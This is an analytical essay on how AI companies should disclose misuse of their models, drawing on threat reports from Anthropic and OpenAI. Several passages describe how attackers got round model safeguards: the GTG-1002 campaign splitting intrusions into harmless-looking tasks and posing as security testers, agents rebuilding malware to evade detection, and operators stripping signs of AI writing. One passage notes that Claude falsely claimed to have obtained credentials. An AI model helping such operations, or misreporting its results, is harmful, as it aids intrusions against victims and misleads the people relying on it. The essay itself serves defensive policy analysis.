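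Those customers have good reason to care that a Chinese company sent their secrets to the United States, even if they do not care that it copied an American company. If they move their work elsewhere, Moonshot and DeepSeek will lose business, a risk that the February disclosure did not create. Anthropic's figures on distillation end before the September report came out, so they cannot show whether the companies have since stopped forwarding requests. A large customer could check by sending traceable test requests and asking Anthropic whether they arrived.

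## What the reports teach adversaries

A threat report that helps a customer or a victim also reaches the people it describes and anyone thinking of copying them. How much that matters depends on which details the report includes. For example, a banned hacker already knows which requests the model refused, but probably not how the company detected the operation.

### What a report can give away

| Detail in the report | Who could learn from it | What defenders gain |
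|---|---|---|
| The company caught the operation | Funders, partners and actors who did not know why they had lost access | Victims and other platforms know to look for it |
| How long it ran | Other actors estimating their own chances | They know which months of records to search |
| Which signals exposed it | The same actor, and others with the same habits | Other companies can look for those signals |
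| Which indicators the company holds | The actor, who can replace them | They can block the operation or search for past contact with it |
| Which methods worked | Imitators | Developers can fix the weakness |
| Which requests the model refused | Actors choosing between models | Outsiders can judge the safeguards |

Published signals and indicators are most useful to the actor described in the report, who may not know what the investigators found. Even the number of accounts found can help that actor. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for a drone swarm. If the team had opened ten, it could learn from the report that Anthropic may have missed one.

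Methods and refusals are more useful to imitators, but imitators can learn about both by using the model. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, and that the developer had asked for innocuous-looking pieces of code instead. Anyone who tried the same requests would soon have found that ChatGPT refused the first kind but not the second.

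Companies can also describe a method without giving readers a usable copy. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) illustrated an extortion case with simulated prompts and ransom notes that gave general descriptions instead of the working details. Readers could see how the criminal organised the attack but could not repeat it by pasting the text into a chatbot.

Some criminals study what defenders publish. Anthropic found that one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect reports from bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws, while preparing attacks on particular companies. Other hackers rushed to exploit flaws that software makers had just fixed, before customers installed the updates. But threat reports seldom contain anything as immediately useful as a bug report, which identifies a specific weakness in a specific product.

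### Removing the signs of AI writing

The best-known example of actors covering their tracks is a scam network, probably in Cambodia, that told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI, which reported the case in October 2025, said the scammers might have been reacting to earlier disruptions or to the wider online discussion of how to spot AI text.

The online discussion is the more likely source. It had been going on for months, and a scammer could have seen it without hearing of a threat report. The scammers' targets could have seen it too, so the scammers had a commercial reason to remove the dashes even if no AI company was looking for them.

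By 2026 the habit had spread to influence operations. Anthropic found operators telling Claude to remove signs that text was machine-written, and some kept lists of banned words in their AI agents' instructions. A Russian-speaking operator who produced content for a radio station in the Central African Republic pushed Claude to drop its usual formatting so that the news would not look automated. Many honest users make the same request because they dislike the style.

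Stop News is a better candidate for an operation that learned from a report. It used fewer AI-made images after OpenAI had specifically remarked on them, although its move into video may also explain the change.

A company could test this by publishing some signals and keeping similar ones secret. Suppose investigators know of two writing habits, each present in 40% of the operations they find, and toss a coin to decide which to publish. A year later, the published habit appears in 15% of operations and the secret one in 30%. The secret habit fell by 10 percentage points, so publication would account for roughly 15 of the 25 points by which the published one fell. A single pair could mislead, since writing habits change for many reasons, but a dozen pairs would give a reasonable estimate. Investigators would also need to find operations without relying on either habit.

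### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic published the most disputed disclosure by an AI company so far on 13 November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of these organisations.

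The hackers had built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and divided each attack into small tasks. An operator entered a target, and Claude's agents mapped its systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in. The operator reviewed the results and decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, the agents collected passwords, explored the network and sorted the data by intelligence value, and the operator approved what to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

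Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work, but that figure seems to leave out building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part and said it had needed people, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the attacks would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

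Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained working passwords when it had not, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

The operators got Claude to help by saying they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, notified organisations it knew were affected and worked with the authorities.

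#### What the critics wanted

Many security specialists objected that they could do little with the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that organisations therefore had no way to check whether the same hackers had attacked them.

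Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted examples of prompts, code and failures. Without them, defenders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated. Others questioned the company's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

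Klein answered that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. This helped the partners and anyone they protected, but not other organisations that Anthropic had not identified as victims.

The critics had a recent example of a more useful report. In October 2025 the security company Volexity had published indicators for a China-linked group that it believed was using AI. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that group's. Specific evidence made it possible to connect the two companies' findings, such as an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages and was also used to register at least one of the accounts.

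The Anthropic report still had some use for defenders. In *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, MITRE broke the campaign down into more than 20 techniques from its ATT&CK catalogue. A security team can use this list to check whether it would notice a similar attack, but not whether GTG-1002 has already been inside its network.

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, defended the AI companies because nobody else can see how attackers use their models. It also acknowledged that the reports are marketing that shows business customers a company can detect and stop misuse. A company that sells AI may benefit if its report makes its model sound impressive and its response sound reassuring, which is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

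#### Did the hackers want to be caught?

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers had wanted publicity. China has its own models, and Saade thought a group seeking secrecy would probably have built something in-house. The hackers might have used a closely watched American service to show Washington what they could do. If so, Anthropic's report gave them the publicity they wanted, which would be an extreme case of emboldening.

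At a congressional hearing that December, Anthropic's Logan Graham testified that the group had used a private network to hide the source of its traffic and had split the attack into pieces that looked harmless on their own (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). These precautions suggest that the group was not seeking attention. It may have thought that Claude was the best tool available and that it could get away with using it for long enough.

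#### What happened in Washington

The report quickly gained political attention. On 26 November, leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic, Google and Quantum Xchange to testify (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). At the hearing on 17 December, Graham called for government testing of models, better channels for sharing information about threats, and more AI tools for defenders. Some Democrats used the case to argue against selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. The American report on the Chinese unit APT1 helped build political support in a similar way in 2013.

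Graham also testified at the hearing that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, a detail the report had left out. The investigation took another ten days, so some of the group's accounts could have stayed open for up to 24 days after the attacks began. Members of Congress needed this information to judge Anthropic's performance, and one of them asked why detection had taken so long. But other attackers could use it to estimate how much time they would have.

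### Whether the report spread the method

Anthropic predicted in November 2025 that the techniques in its report would spread. In September 2026 it wrote that the operating model of the group in that report "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". State services, criminals and lone individuals were all directing AI agents through most stages of an attack.

The report may have taught hackers the method, and some may well have tried it because they had read that it worked. The report showed that the method could work against important targets, outlined how the parts fitted together and mentioned the cover story that had persuaded Claude to help. Journalists then spread the news to people who would never have read the original.

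But criminals had started using AI agents in this way before November. The extortionist in Anthropic's August report had used Claude Code to help break into at least 17 organisations, steal their data and set ransoms, all in about a month. Researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 that automated large parts of a ransomware attack.

Hackers can also download working frameworks. Anthropic found that the hotel-platform extortionist GTG-50020 and the hacktivist GTG-50029 had used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI. Someone who has such a framework doesn't need to reconstruct one from a 13-page report that contains no prompts, code or tool names. The critics' main complaint was that the report left out these details, but the omissions are also evidence that it had limited value to imitators.

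Better models probably also contributed. A framework has to do whatever planning and error-checking the model cannot, so frameworks become easier to build as models improve. This would have spread the method even if Anthropic had published nothing.

The claim that the method has reached every class of actor also covers only the actors Anthropic investigated. Anthropic described its published hacking cases as unconnected and did not claim that the actors had copied GTG-1002. Overall, the evidence suggests that imitation of the report explains little of the spread. Public frameworks and better models are enough to explain most of it.

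Anthropic could check its own records for signs that attackers imitated the campaign it reported. The 832 hacking accounts it studied cover the months before and after the report. If the share using agents to run attacks rose steadily throughout, the report probably had little effect. A sudden jump in late November would suggest imitation, unless a new model or framework came out at the same time. The clearest evidence would be a request in which an actor gave Claude the report and asked for help reproducing the campaign.

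### Why indicators expire sooner

Hackers used to have to do skilled work to replace their tools each time defenders detected them. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, has automated much of that work by using AI agents to rebuild its malware after detection.

The group attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. According to Anthropic, the agents kept changing the malware until security products no longer detected it, then prepared the new version for use. Other agents registered web domains and set up the servers that sent phishing emails. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

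Some of the group's malware also stopped security updates on infected computers, so those computers might never receive a new detection signature, however quickly a security company produced it.

Anthropic wrote that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. The qualifier is justified, because Anthropic did not report how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded. The case is still good evidence that a file signature can stop being useful much sooner than it did when people had to do all the rebuilding.

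Descriptions of a method should stay useful longer than details of specific malware. GTG-20006 broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and changed their settings to send guests' traffic to the group's servers. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026. A Wi-Fi provider can check for unexpected changes to its settings regardless of which version of the malware the group is using that day.

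#### Public or private

How long an indicator stays useful affects whether it is better to publish it or share it privately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company can share an indicator with 20 partners, and it stays useful for 60 days because the attacker does not learn of it. Or the company can publish it to 2,000 defenders, but then the attacker will see it and replace whatever it identifies. Multiplying the number of defenders by the days of protection gives a rough measure of the benefit.

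| Choice | Defenders | Useful life | Defender-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share privately | 20 | 60 days | 1,200 |
| Publish, slow attacker | 2,000 | 5 days | 10,000 |
| Publish, fast attacker | 2,000 | 6 hours | 500 |

Against the slow attacker, publishing an indicator is over eight times as useful as sharing it privately, but against the fast one it is less than half as useful. The two are equally useful when a published indicator lasts 0.6 days, or about 14 hours.

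Private sharing is better here only because secrecy keeps the indicator useful for longer. If the attacker rebuilds its tools every six hours anyway, sharing with 20 partners gives 5 defender-days, compared with 500 from publication.

GTG-20006 complicates the choice further because its agents reacted to security products rather than to reports. Suppose one of the 20 partners makes security software for 5,000 organisations and quietly adds the indicator to its product. If the attacker did not notice for 60 days, the benefit would be 300,000 defender-days. If the attacker's agents discovered the detection by testing their malware against the product, and rebuilt the malware within six hours, the benefit would be 1,250 defender-days, even though nothing had been published.

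An organisation that takes a day to add new indicators to its systems gets no protection from one that expires in six hours. But it can still search its old records for the expired indicator, which may reveal a past break-in. For example, the records may show that a computer contacted a network address before the attacker abandoned it. The table leaves out this benefit, so it makes publication look less useful than it is.

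### The case for openness

Victims have the strongest claim to the details. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political organisations, planted malicious code in one victim's backups, so if that organisation noticed the attack and used them to restore its systems, it would infect them again. Anthropic published network addresses and domains connected with the hacktivist, and other organisations can check their own records for them. A small political party or local news site is unlikely to belong to an AI company's private sharing network, so a public list may be its only chance to learn that it was attacked.

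Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. For example, researchers could correct OpenAI's overestimate of Stop News's reach because OpenAI had publicly described the operation's supposed partnerships. If OpenAI had only reported confidentially to a few partners, the error might have gone uncorrected.

Anthropic became more open in its reporting after its espionage report was criticized, although it has not said that the criticism was the reason. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, noted that the September 2026 report included snippets of malicious code and prompts. These and the indicators meet some of the demands that Beaumont and Easterly had made ten months earlier.

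There is more direct evidence that defenders learn from public reports than that adversaries do. Anthropic found many accounts belonging to North Korean remote-work fraudsters through public reporting, then found more through private sharing. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that also publishes its investigations, tipped it off about the radio operator in the Central African Republic. The evidence is uneven partly because defenders like to credit their sources and criminals have no reason to. Even so, most of the harm from ordinary threat reports is inferred rather than documented.

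### Why biological cases need more restraint

That balance changes when a report concerns research that could make a disease more dangerous. A hacker's server address may be worthless within a day, but a method for altering a virus could stay useful for decades. Software makers can fix a published flaw far faster than anyone can develop a vaccine and give it to millions of people. Relatively few defenders could use the technical details, mainly specialists in government, laboratories and AI companies, so a company can also reach most of them privately.

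Anthropic published five biological cases in September 2026. It named some of the viruses or groups of viruses, but withheld the countries, research institutions and specific techniques. It also did not name the competitor's models to which one platform had redirected requests that Claude would refuse. That last omission probably matters, because naming a more permissive model would have told other researchers which model to use, while Anthropic could warn the model's developer directly.

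Even a careful report gives adversaries some useful information. Anthropic explained in general terms what its biological classifier was designed to block and why other worrying work had got through. Policymakers need to know about these limits, but people who want to exploit them can read the same explanation. The cases also show other state laboratories that their counterparts consider American models worth obtaining covertly.

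The scientists in the report need protection too. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm, and it withheld their identities partly because exposure could endanger them. Some may not have known the full purpose of their work. Anthropic cited the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

News coverage can remove that distinction. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026), presents as fact something Anthropic had been careful not to claim. Anthropic's report named nobody, so readers could not easily connect the accusation to a particular person. Colleagues might still guess, since few laboratories may be working on the same virus in the same way.

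Complete silence would also have drawbacks. Tests can show that a model could help with dangerous research, but not that anyone is trying to use it that way. Anthropic believed that no private company had previously published evidence that its own platform may have been misused to develop biological weapons. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That figure helps readers see that the five cases are exceptions without revealing dangerous details.

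But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account. They do not know which institutions it included or how it decided that a project was ordinary, and it could hardly publish the underlying conversations. Critics of the espionage report could reasonably ask for network addresses and code samples, but in the biological cases, the evidence needed to verify the account would often be dangerous to publish.

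## How reporting should differ by actor

A detail that protects victims in one case may help only the attacker in another, and biology is an extreme example. A company therefore shouldn't use the same template for all its threat reports. The table below lists a suggested default for each type of actor. "E" marks entries supported by at least some cases or studies, and "T" marks entries based on theory.

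| Actor | Likely effect of exposure | Publish | Withhold | Tell privately | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers | They change tools and carry on (E) | Methods, indicators, and the country if the evidence is good (E) | The signals that gave them away (T) | Victims, governments, security companies (E) | Victims at once; the public after partners have acted (T) |
| Influence operators | Many carry on, and some contractors advertise the exposure (E) | Verified reach, fake outlets, the contractor's legal name (T) | Flattering names and unverified boasts (T) | Platforms, and people whose names the operators used (E) | Soon if the campaign has an audience or targets individuals; otherwise in a periodic summary (T) |
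| Extortion and malware criminals | A short interruption at most (E) | Methods and indicators (E) | Victims' names and the gang's threats (T) | Victims, their customers, police (T) | Victims within hours (E); the public once victims are secure (T) |
| Scam centres | Little on scammers; potential victims may become warier (E) | Scripts, app names, web addresses (T) | Tricks for passing app-store checks (T) | App stores, banks, messaging services, police (T) | At once, while the scam is running (T) |
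| Hacktivists and lone individuals | Publicity may please those known by a handle (T) | Totals, and methods that others need to guard against (T) | Manifestos and links to stolen data (T) | Victims; police if a life is at risk (T) | Police at once; the public after any investigation (T) |
| Identifiable companies | It depends on whether their customers mind (E) | Legal name, evidence, level of confidence (E) | Junior employees and unconfirmed clients (T) | Customers whose data leaked, regulators, the company itself (T) | After the company has had a chance to reply (T) |
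| People seeking biological or other weapons | Unknown; one operator returned within days of an unpublicised ban (E) | General patterns and the number of cases (T) | Techniques, laboratories, names of more permissive models (T) | Governments, affected AI companies, specialists (T) | Privately at once; publicly after specialists have checked the text (T) |

Most of the advice on what to withhold is theory, because no company has compared reports that included a detail with reports that left it out. The evidence behind an E isn't always strong. The entry on scam victims, for example, rests largely on what scammers told one another on forums.

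### Naming people and organisations

A legal name puts more pressure on a firm than a nickname does, but it also does much more harm if the AI company has made a mistake. Suppose a correct accusation does an amount of good G, a false one does an amount of harm H, and p is the probability that the attribution is right. Naming is worthwhile if

pG > (1 − p)H, or p > H ÷ (G + H)

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a company should be more than 80% sure before it names anyone. While it is still unsure who was responsible, it can publish the case under a number or nickname, which can hardly hurt an innocent firm.

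Anthropic's choices in September 2026 roughly fit this rule. It named LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, as the firms behind two influence operations. In two Chinese surveillance cases, it had only low or medium confidence that the actor was a government contractor, and it named no company.

It was less careful about bystanders. It described two members of a Chinese espionage group as undergraduates, then named two security companies, one where one of the students had interned and one where the same student was interviewing for a job. It accused neither company of wrongdoing. These details may interest researchers who study how Chinese hackers find work, but a hurried reader could end up suspecting both companies.

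An AI company that plans to name a firm should ask the firm for comment first, as a newspaper would. Once the AI company has closed the accounts and saved the evidence, asking has little downside, and the reply may reveal that one employee was acting alone.

Companies should usually let prosecutors decide whether to publish individuals' legal names, because people accused in a blog post can't easily respond as they could in court. Companies can still give the names to the police. Deciding whether to publish online handles is harder, because investigators use them to link cases but some hackers build a reputation on them. A reasonable compromise is to include the handle in the list of indicators but keep it out of headings and summaries.

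### Publishing now or later

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to warn the US government about dangerous abilities in new AI models. Whoever found one would tell a central coordinator, who would pass noteworthy reports to the agencies and companies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible to act before the public heard. The proposal is loosely based on how security researchers disclose software flaws. Although it covers what models can do rather than what banned users did, its order of disclosure also suits threat reports, because the people who can reduce the harm hear first.

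Unlike a software flaw, an operator can react to being discovered. An operator who loses 20 accounts in one morning may start destroying evidence that afternoon, so the ban is a warning even if the company publishes nothing. In a slow influence campaign with no immediate victims, the company might leave the accounts open for a few days so that it and social media platforms can close the operator's accounts at the same time, but it shouldn't wait while a gang is inside a victim's network.

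The wait for partners also needs a deadline, or one slow partner could hold up a warning indefinitely. Seven days seems a sensible maximum when readers can protect themselves, as with a scam, and 30 days in most other cases, though both numbers are judgement calls. Technical details about weapons may never be safe to publish. Anthropic says only that it shares information "when relevant", so outsiders can't tell whether it is delaying a warning or has decided to say nothing.

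### Full lists, partial lists and totals

For each indicator, a company can ask who could act on it. In a case involving fake dating apps, Anthropic published many of the apps' names, along with web domains and a server address. It described in general terms how the apps got through app-store reviews, and gave the specifics only to Apple and Google. Anyone can avoid a suspicious app or block a domain, but only Apple and Google can fix their review processes. Publishing the specifics could also have helped other fraudsters copy the method.

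For LKM's fake news sites, Anthropic published a sample and offered the full list separately. This works well for researchers who know to ask, but badly for a small newspaper that doesn't know one of the sites has been rewriting its articles. A company could let anyone check a single web address against the full list, but operators could then use the tool to find which of their sites the company had missed.

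Reports on weapons can describe progress without revealing methods. Anthropic wrote that a team in northern Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and wanted to build a missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. Those facts help governments judge the threat, but nobody could build a weapon from them. Explaining which guidance problems Claude had solved would be much riskier.

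Totals work well when details would mainly draw attention to the offender. For example, a company could publish how many users it banned each year for planning violence and how many of those it reported to the police. It would still need to describe a lone hacker's method if other organisations were vulnerable to it, but it should leave out details that could further harm the victims. GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, built a service for looking up members of a political movement by name, and publishing its address would help people find the victims.

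### Reach, names and small campaigns

A report on an influence operation should give the reach that investigators could confirm and list the platforms they didn't check. A contractor who ran the operation will struggle to impress a client if the report shows that no video had more than four views.

Reports should treat operators' own figures with particular care. BBS's platform, which targeted voters in Malaysia, controlled about a thousand fake accounts on X, and its dashboard reported that they had generated millions of engagements for one senior official. Anthropic warned that it could not verify these figures, and rated the operation Category 2 on the Breakout Scale. But its report also named the platform and reprinted the platform's description of itself as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", so a politician looking for such a service would learn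 where to buy one.

Companies should give actors and campaigns dull names. A name that suggests stealth or power would be more useful in a contractor's sales pitch than one of Anthropic's GTG numbers. OpenAI's name for the Chinese social media team's campaign, Data Center Bandwagon, makes the operators sound like followers. This is a guess about how clients think, but a dull name has almost no downside, except that journalists may find it harder to remember.

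Companies can usually wait until a periodic summary to report operations that reached almost nobody. One candidate is the Kenyan tweet campaign, which Anthropic placed in Category 1 but gave its own case study.

Researchers could fairly object that if companies stay silent about a threat, the people it targets won't hear about it from them. Kenya votes in 2027, and a local journalist who knew the campaign's hashtags could watch for the operator's return. A small case may also be part of a larger one, and nobody will discover the connection if each company keeps its part private. A summary can answer much of this objection if it lists the hashtags, accounts and websites for every case and leaves out only the dramatic story. Some people need a warning before the summary comes out, so the company has to contact them directly.

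Reach is also a poor guide to harm when operators choose their victims one by one. Anthropic put an operation linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, in Category 2. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. They also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. If those profiles reached the Iranian authorities, the people in them could be in serious danger, even if few people read the operation's public posts. A case like this calls for immediate private warnings and a prompt report.

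### Warnings for scam victims

The dating-app case also shows how specific a scam warning needs to be. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps where most profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users bought coins to keep matching and messaging.

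People who suspect a fake profile often ask for a video call. On these apps, a call would have reassured them, because the studio paid real people to take the calls and follow users on social media. About one profile in four belonged to such a worker. Advising readers to insist on a video call would therefore have made the scam more convincing. Listing the apps and explaining how they made money would be better.

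Few people looking for a date read threat reports, so someone else has to warn them. Apple and Google presumably know who installed the apps, which an AI company does not, and banks can warn customers when they make a payment. Police adverts seemed to work best when they reached people already searching for an attack. Warnings timed this way may also work for victims, although they are a very different audience.

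### Two reports from start to finish

LKM is a contractor whose campaign had low reach. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to it, each with a matching X account, along with more than 250 other accounts that commented on the stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little visible engagement. A report on the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who stole data and threatened to leak it, should be very different. The following timetable applies the rules above to both cases and is not a record of what Anthropic did.

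| Time | Influence contractor | Data-extortion gang |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Save the evidence; send X and the web hosts the full list of sites and accounts | Ban the accounts; warn victims; tell the owners of stolen API keys to cancel them |
| First week | Ban the accounts as the platforms act; measure the audience | Send indicators to security companies and police; help victims warn their own customers |
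| Weeks two to four | Ask the firm for a reply; have a second analyst check the attribution | Publish methods and indicators once victims have shut the gang out |
| Next periodic summary | Publish a short entry with the firm's legal name | Report whether the gang has returned |

The entry on the contractor could be three sentences long. It would state that LKM Company, an advertising agency in France, used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites. It would also state that the sites carried almost 9,000 articles, most of which drew little response, and that investigators do not know who paid for them. A list of the sites would follow.

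The legal name matters more than the length. LKM is an advertising agency, so it probably has ordinary clients who would rather not share an agency with a propaganda campaign. Anthropic published the name, but its heading also described the operation as "spanning six continents". That accurately describes the audiences LKM was targeting, but it would also make the agency look impressive to potential clients.

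The report on the gang would be longer and mostly technical, and would come out sooner. One affiliate used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a victim warned the next day may already have lost everything. Another affiliate breached a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. If the AI company warned only the provider, those customers would depend on the provider to pass the warning on.

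A gang's threats also work better when victims believe it can carry them out. The affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current in the home electric-car chargers of an energy company's customers. The energy company needs to hear about that claim immediately. Anthropic also printed it in its report, without naming the company. It would be safer to leave such a claim out until someone has confirmed it, because the gang could show the report to its next victim. Reports should also not name victims without their consent, since publicity adds to the pressure to pay.

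### Private channels

According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement that AI companies signed through the Frontier Model Forum covers three kinds of information:

- flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI
- unauthorised access to advanced models, or manipulation of them
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so it suits cases involving state hackers and weapons. A romance scam or a batch of fake tweets probably falls outside it, so companies need another way to share information about those. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan operator suggests that at least two companies have one.

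Victims need a notice that is more practical than a threat report. It should give the dates, the accounts or systems involved, the relevant indicators and the name of someone to call. Scammers often send fake security alerts, so victims also need a way to check that the notice is genuine, such as a phone number on the AI company's official website.

### When to call the police

Canadian police said an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

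OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Staff had reviewed the account after an automated system detected it, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

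A threat report about an unnamed teenager's violent conversations would have warned nobody in Tumbler Ridge, and might have given the teenager an audience. A call to the police could have led someone to intervene, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, to account for users who may be dangerous even if they don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account under the new criteria, and promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. OpenAI made these promises under pressure. The Logic reported that ministers had threatened to change the law quickly if OpenAI didn't improve how it escalated such cases.

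Outsiders still can't judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province alleges that the company failed to warn police about conversations it had flagged (Tech Times, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026), and its attorney general complained that the province had not been able to get the conversations (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

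Looser criteria lead companies to refer many more harmless people to the police, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reviews 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five belong to people who will attack someone. Under strict criteria, it refers four of the five and 2% of the others, or about 204 people. Under looser criteria, it refers all five and 10% of the others, or about 1,005 people. The company has identified one more attacker, and the police have about 800 more people to investigate, nearly all of them harmless.

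Many people would accept that trade to prevent a mass shooting, but only if the police can handle the extra work. O'Brien and colleagues similarly warned that companies that fear liability for not reporting dangerous AI capabilities may report too much and overwhelm the people who have to respond. A company should therefore agree on its referral criteria with the police and later ask them which referrals were useful.

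### What the law requires

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced in June, would require chatbots to respond when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The operator would also have to give a new regulator any criteria it uses for notifying police about such users, the number of notifications, and the circumstances of each. The published version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice an investigation.

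These rules ask a company to disclose its criteria for calling the police, "if any", but do not oblige it to make such a call. They cover only the risk of death or serious injury, so a company could comply while publishing nothing about scams, hacking or propaganda.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was eager for the online safety bill but thought it fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). By September she was also asking for a change to the Criminal Code, The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Later that month Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) noted in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant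 this bill or a separate one.

European rules focus on serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the safety and security part of the EU's AI Code of Practice must report such incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies would presumably have to report a user's misuse if it caused enough harm, but almost certainly not a propaganda campaign that nobody read.

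Since 2023, China has had a broader law that requires AI companies to report users' misuse to the authorities. Such a law could help the police catch fraudsters, but it can also endanger people if the government treats criticism as misuse. Any country that adopts a general reporting duty would need to define misuse narrowly.

None of these rules requires a company to publish an account of a particular operation. The Canadian bill would make some statistics public, and the European and Chinese reports go to the authorities. Companies therefore remain largely free to choose which operations the public hears about.

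### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI had an interest in both of the Chinese campaigns it exposed in June 2026. One criticised data centres, which OpenAI needs. The other, which it named Tech and Tariffs, had links to a network of apparently fake accounts that claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI called these allegations "entirely false" and may well be right, but it was judging an accusation against itself. The same report described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership, so readers had to separate the evidence about the accounts from OpenAI's argument for its own plans.

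Under the rules suggested here, campaigns that small would normally go into a periodic summary. OpenAI published a separate report because the operators were testing arguments against American AI infrastructure. One way to check for bias is to keep the evidence the same, reverse the politics, and ask whether OpenAI would have published a separate report on Chinese accounts that praised data centres to an equally tiny audience.

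Anthropic has similar conflicts of interest. It relied on evidence that only it held when it accused competitors of illicit distillation. It also advised customers to buy AI access only through authorised channels, and concluded from its biological cases that "the only safe way" to offer advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for trusted users. Both recommendations may be sound, but Anthropic would benefit commercially if customers and governments followed them.

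Outside reviewers could help if they see more than the finished reports. A reviewer who reads only a draft can check its attribution and its estimate of reach, but can't tell which cases the company left out. It would be better to give the reviewer a random sample of closed cases each year, published or not. If the company had wrongly suppressed 10% of its cases, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The reviewer would still have to recognise it, so the company would need specialists for the biological cases. The reviewer would also have to read private conversations, which would require strict confidentiality rules.

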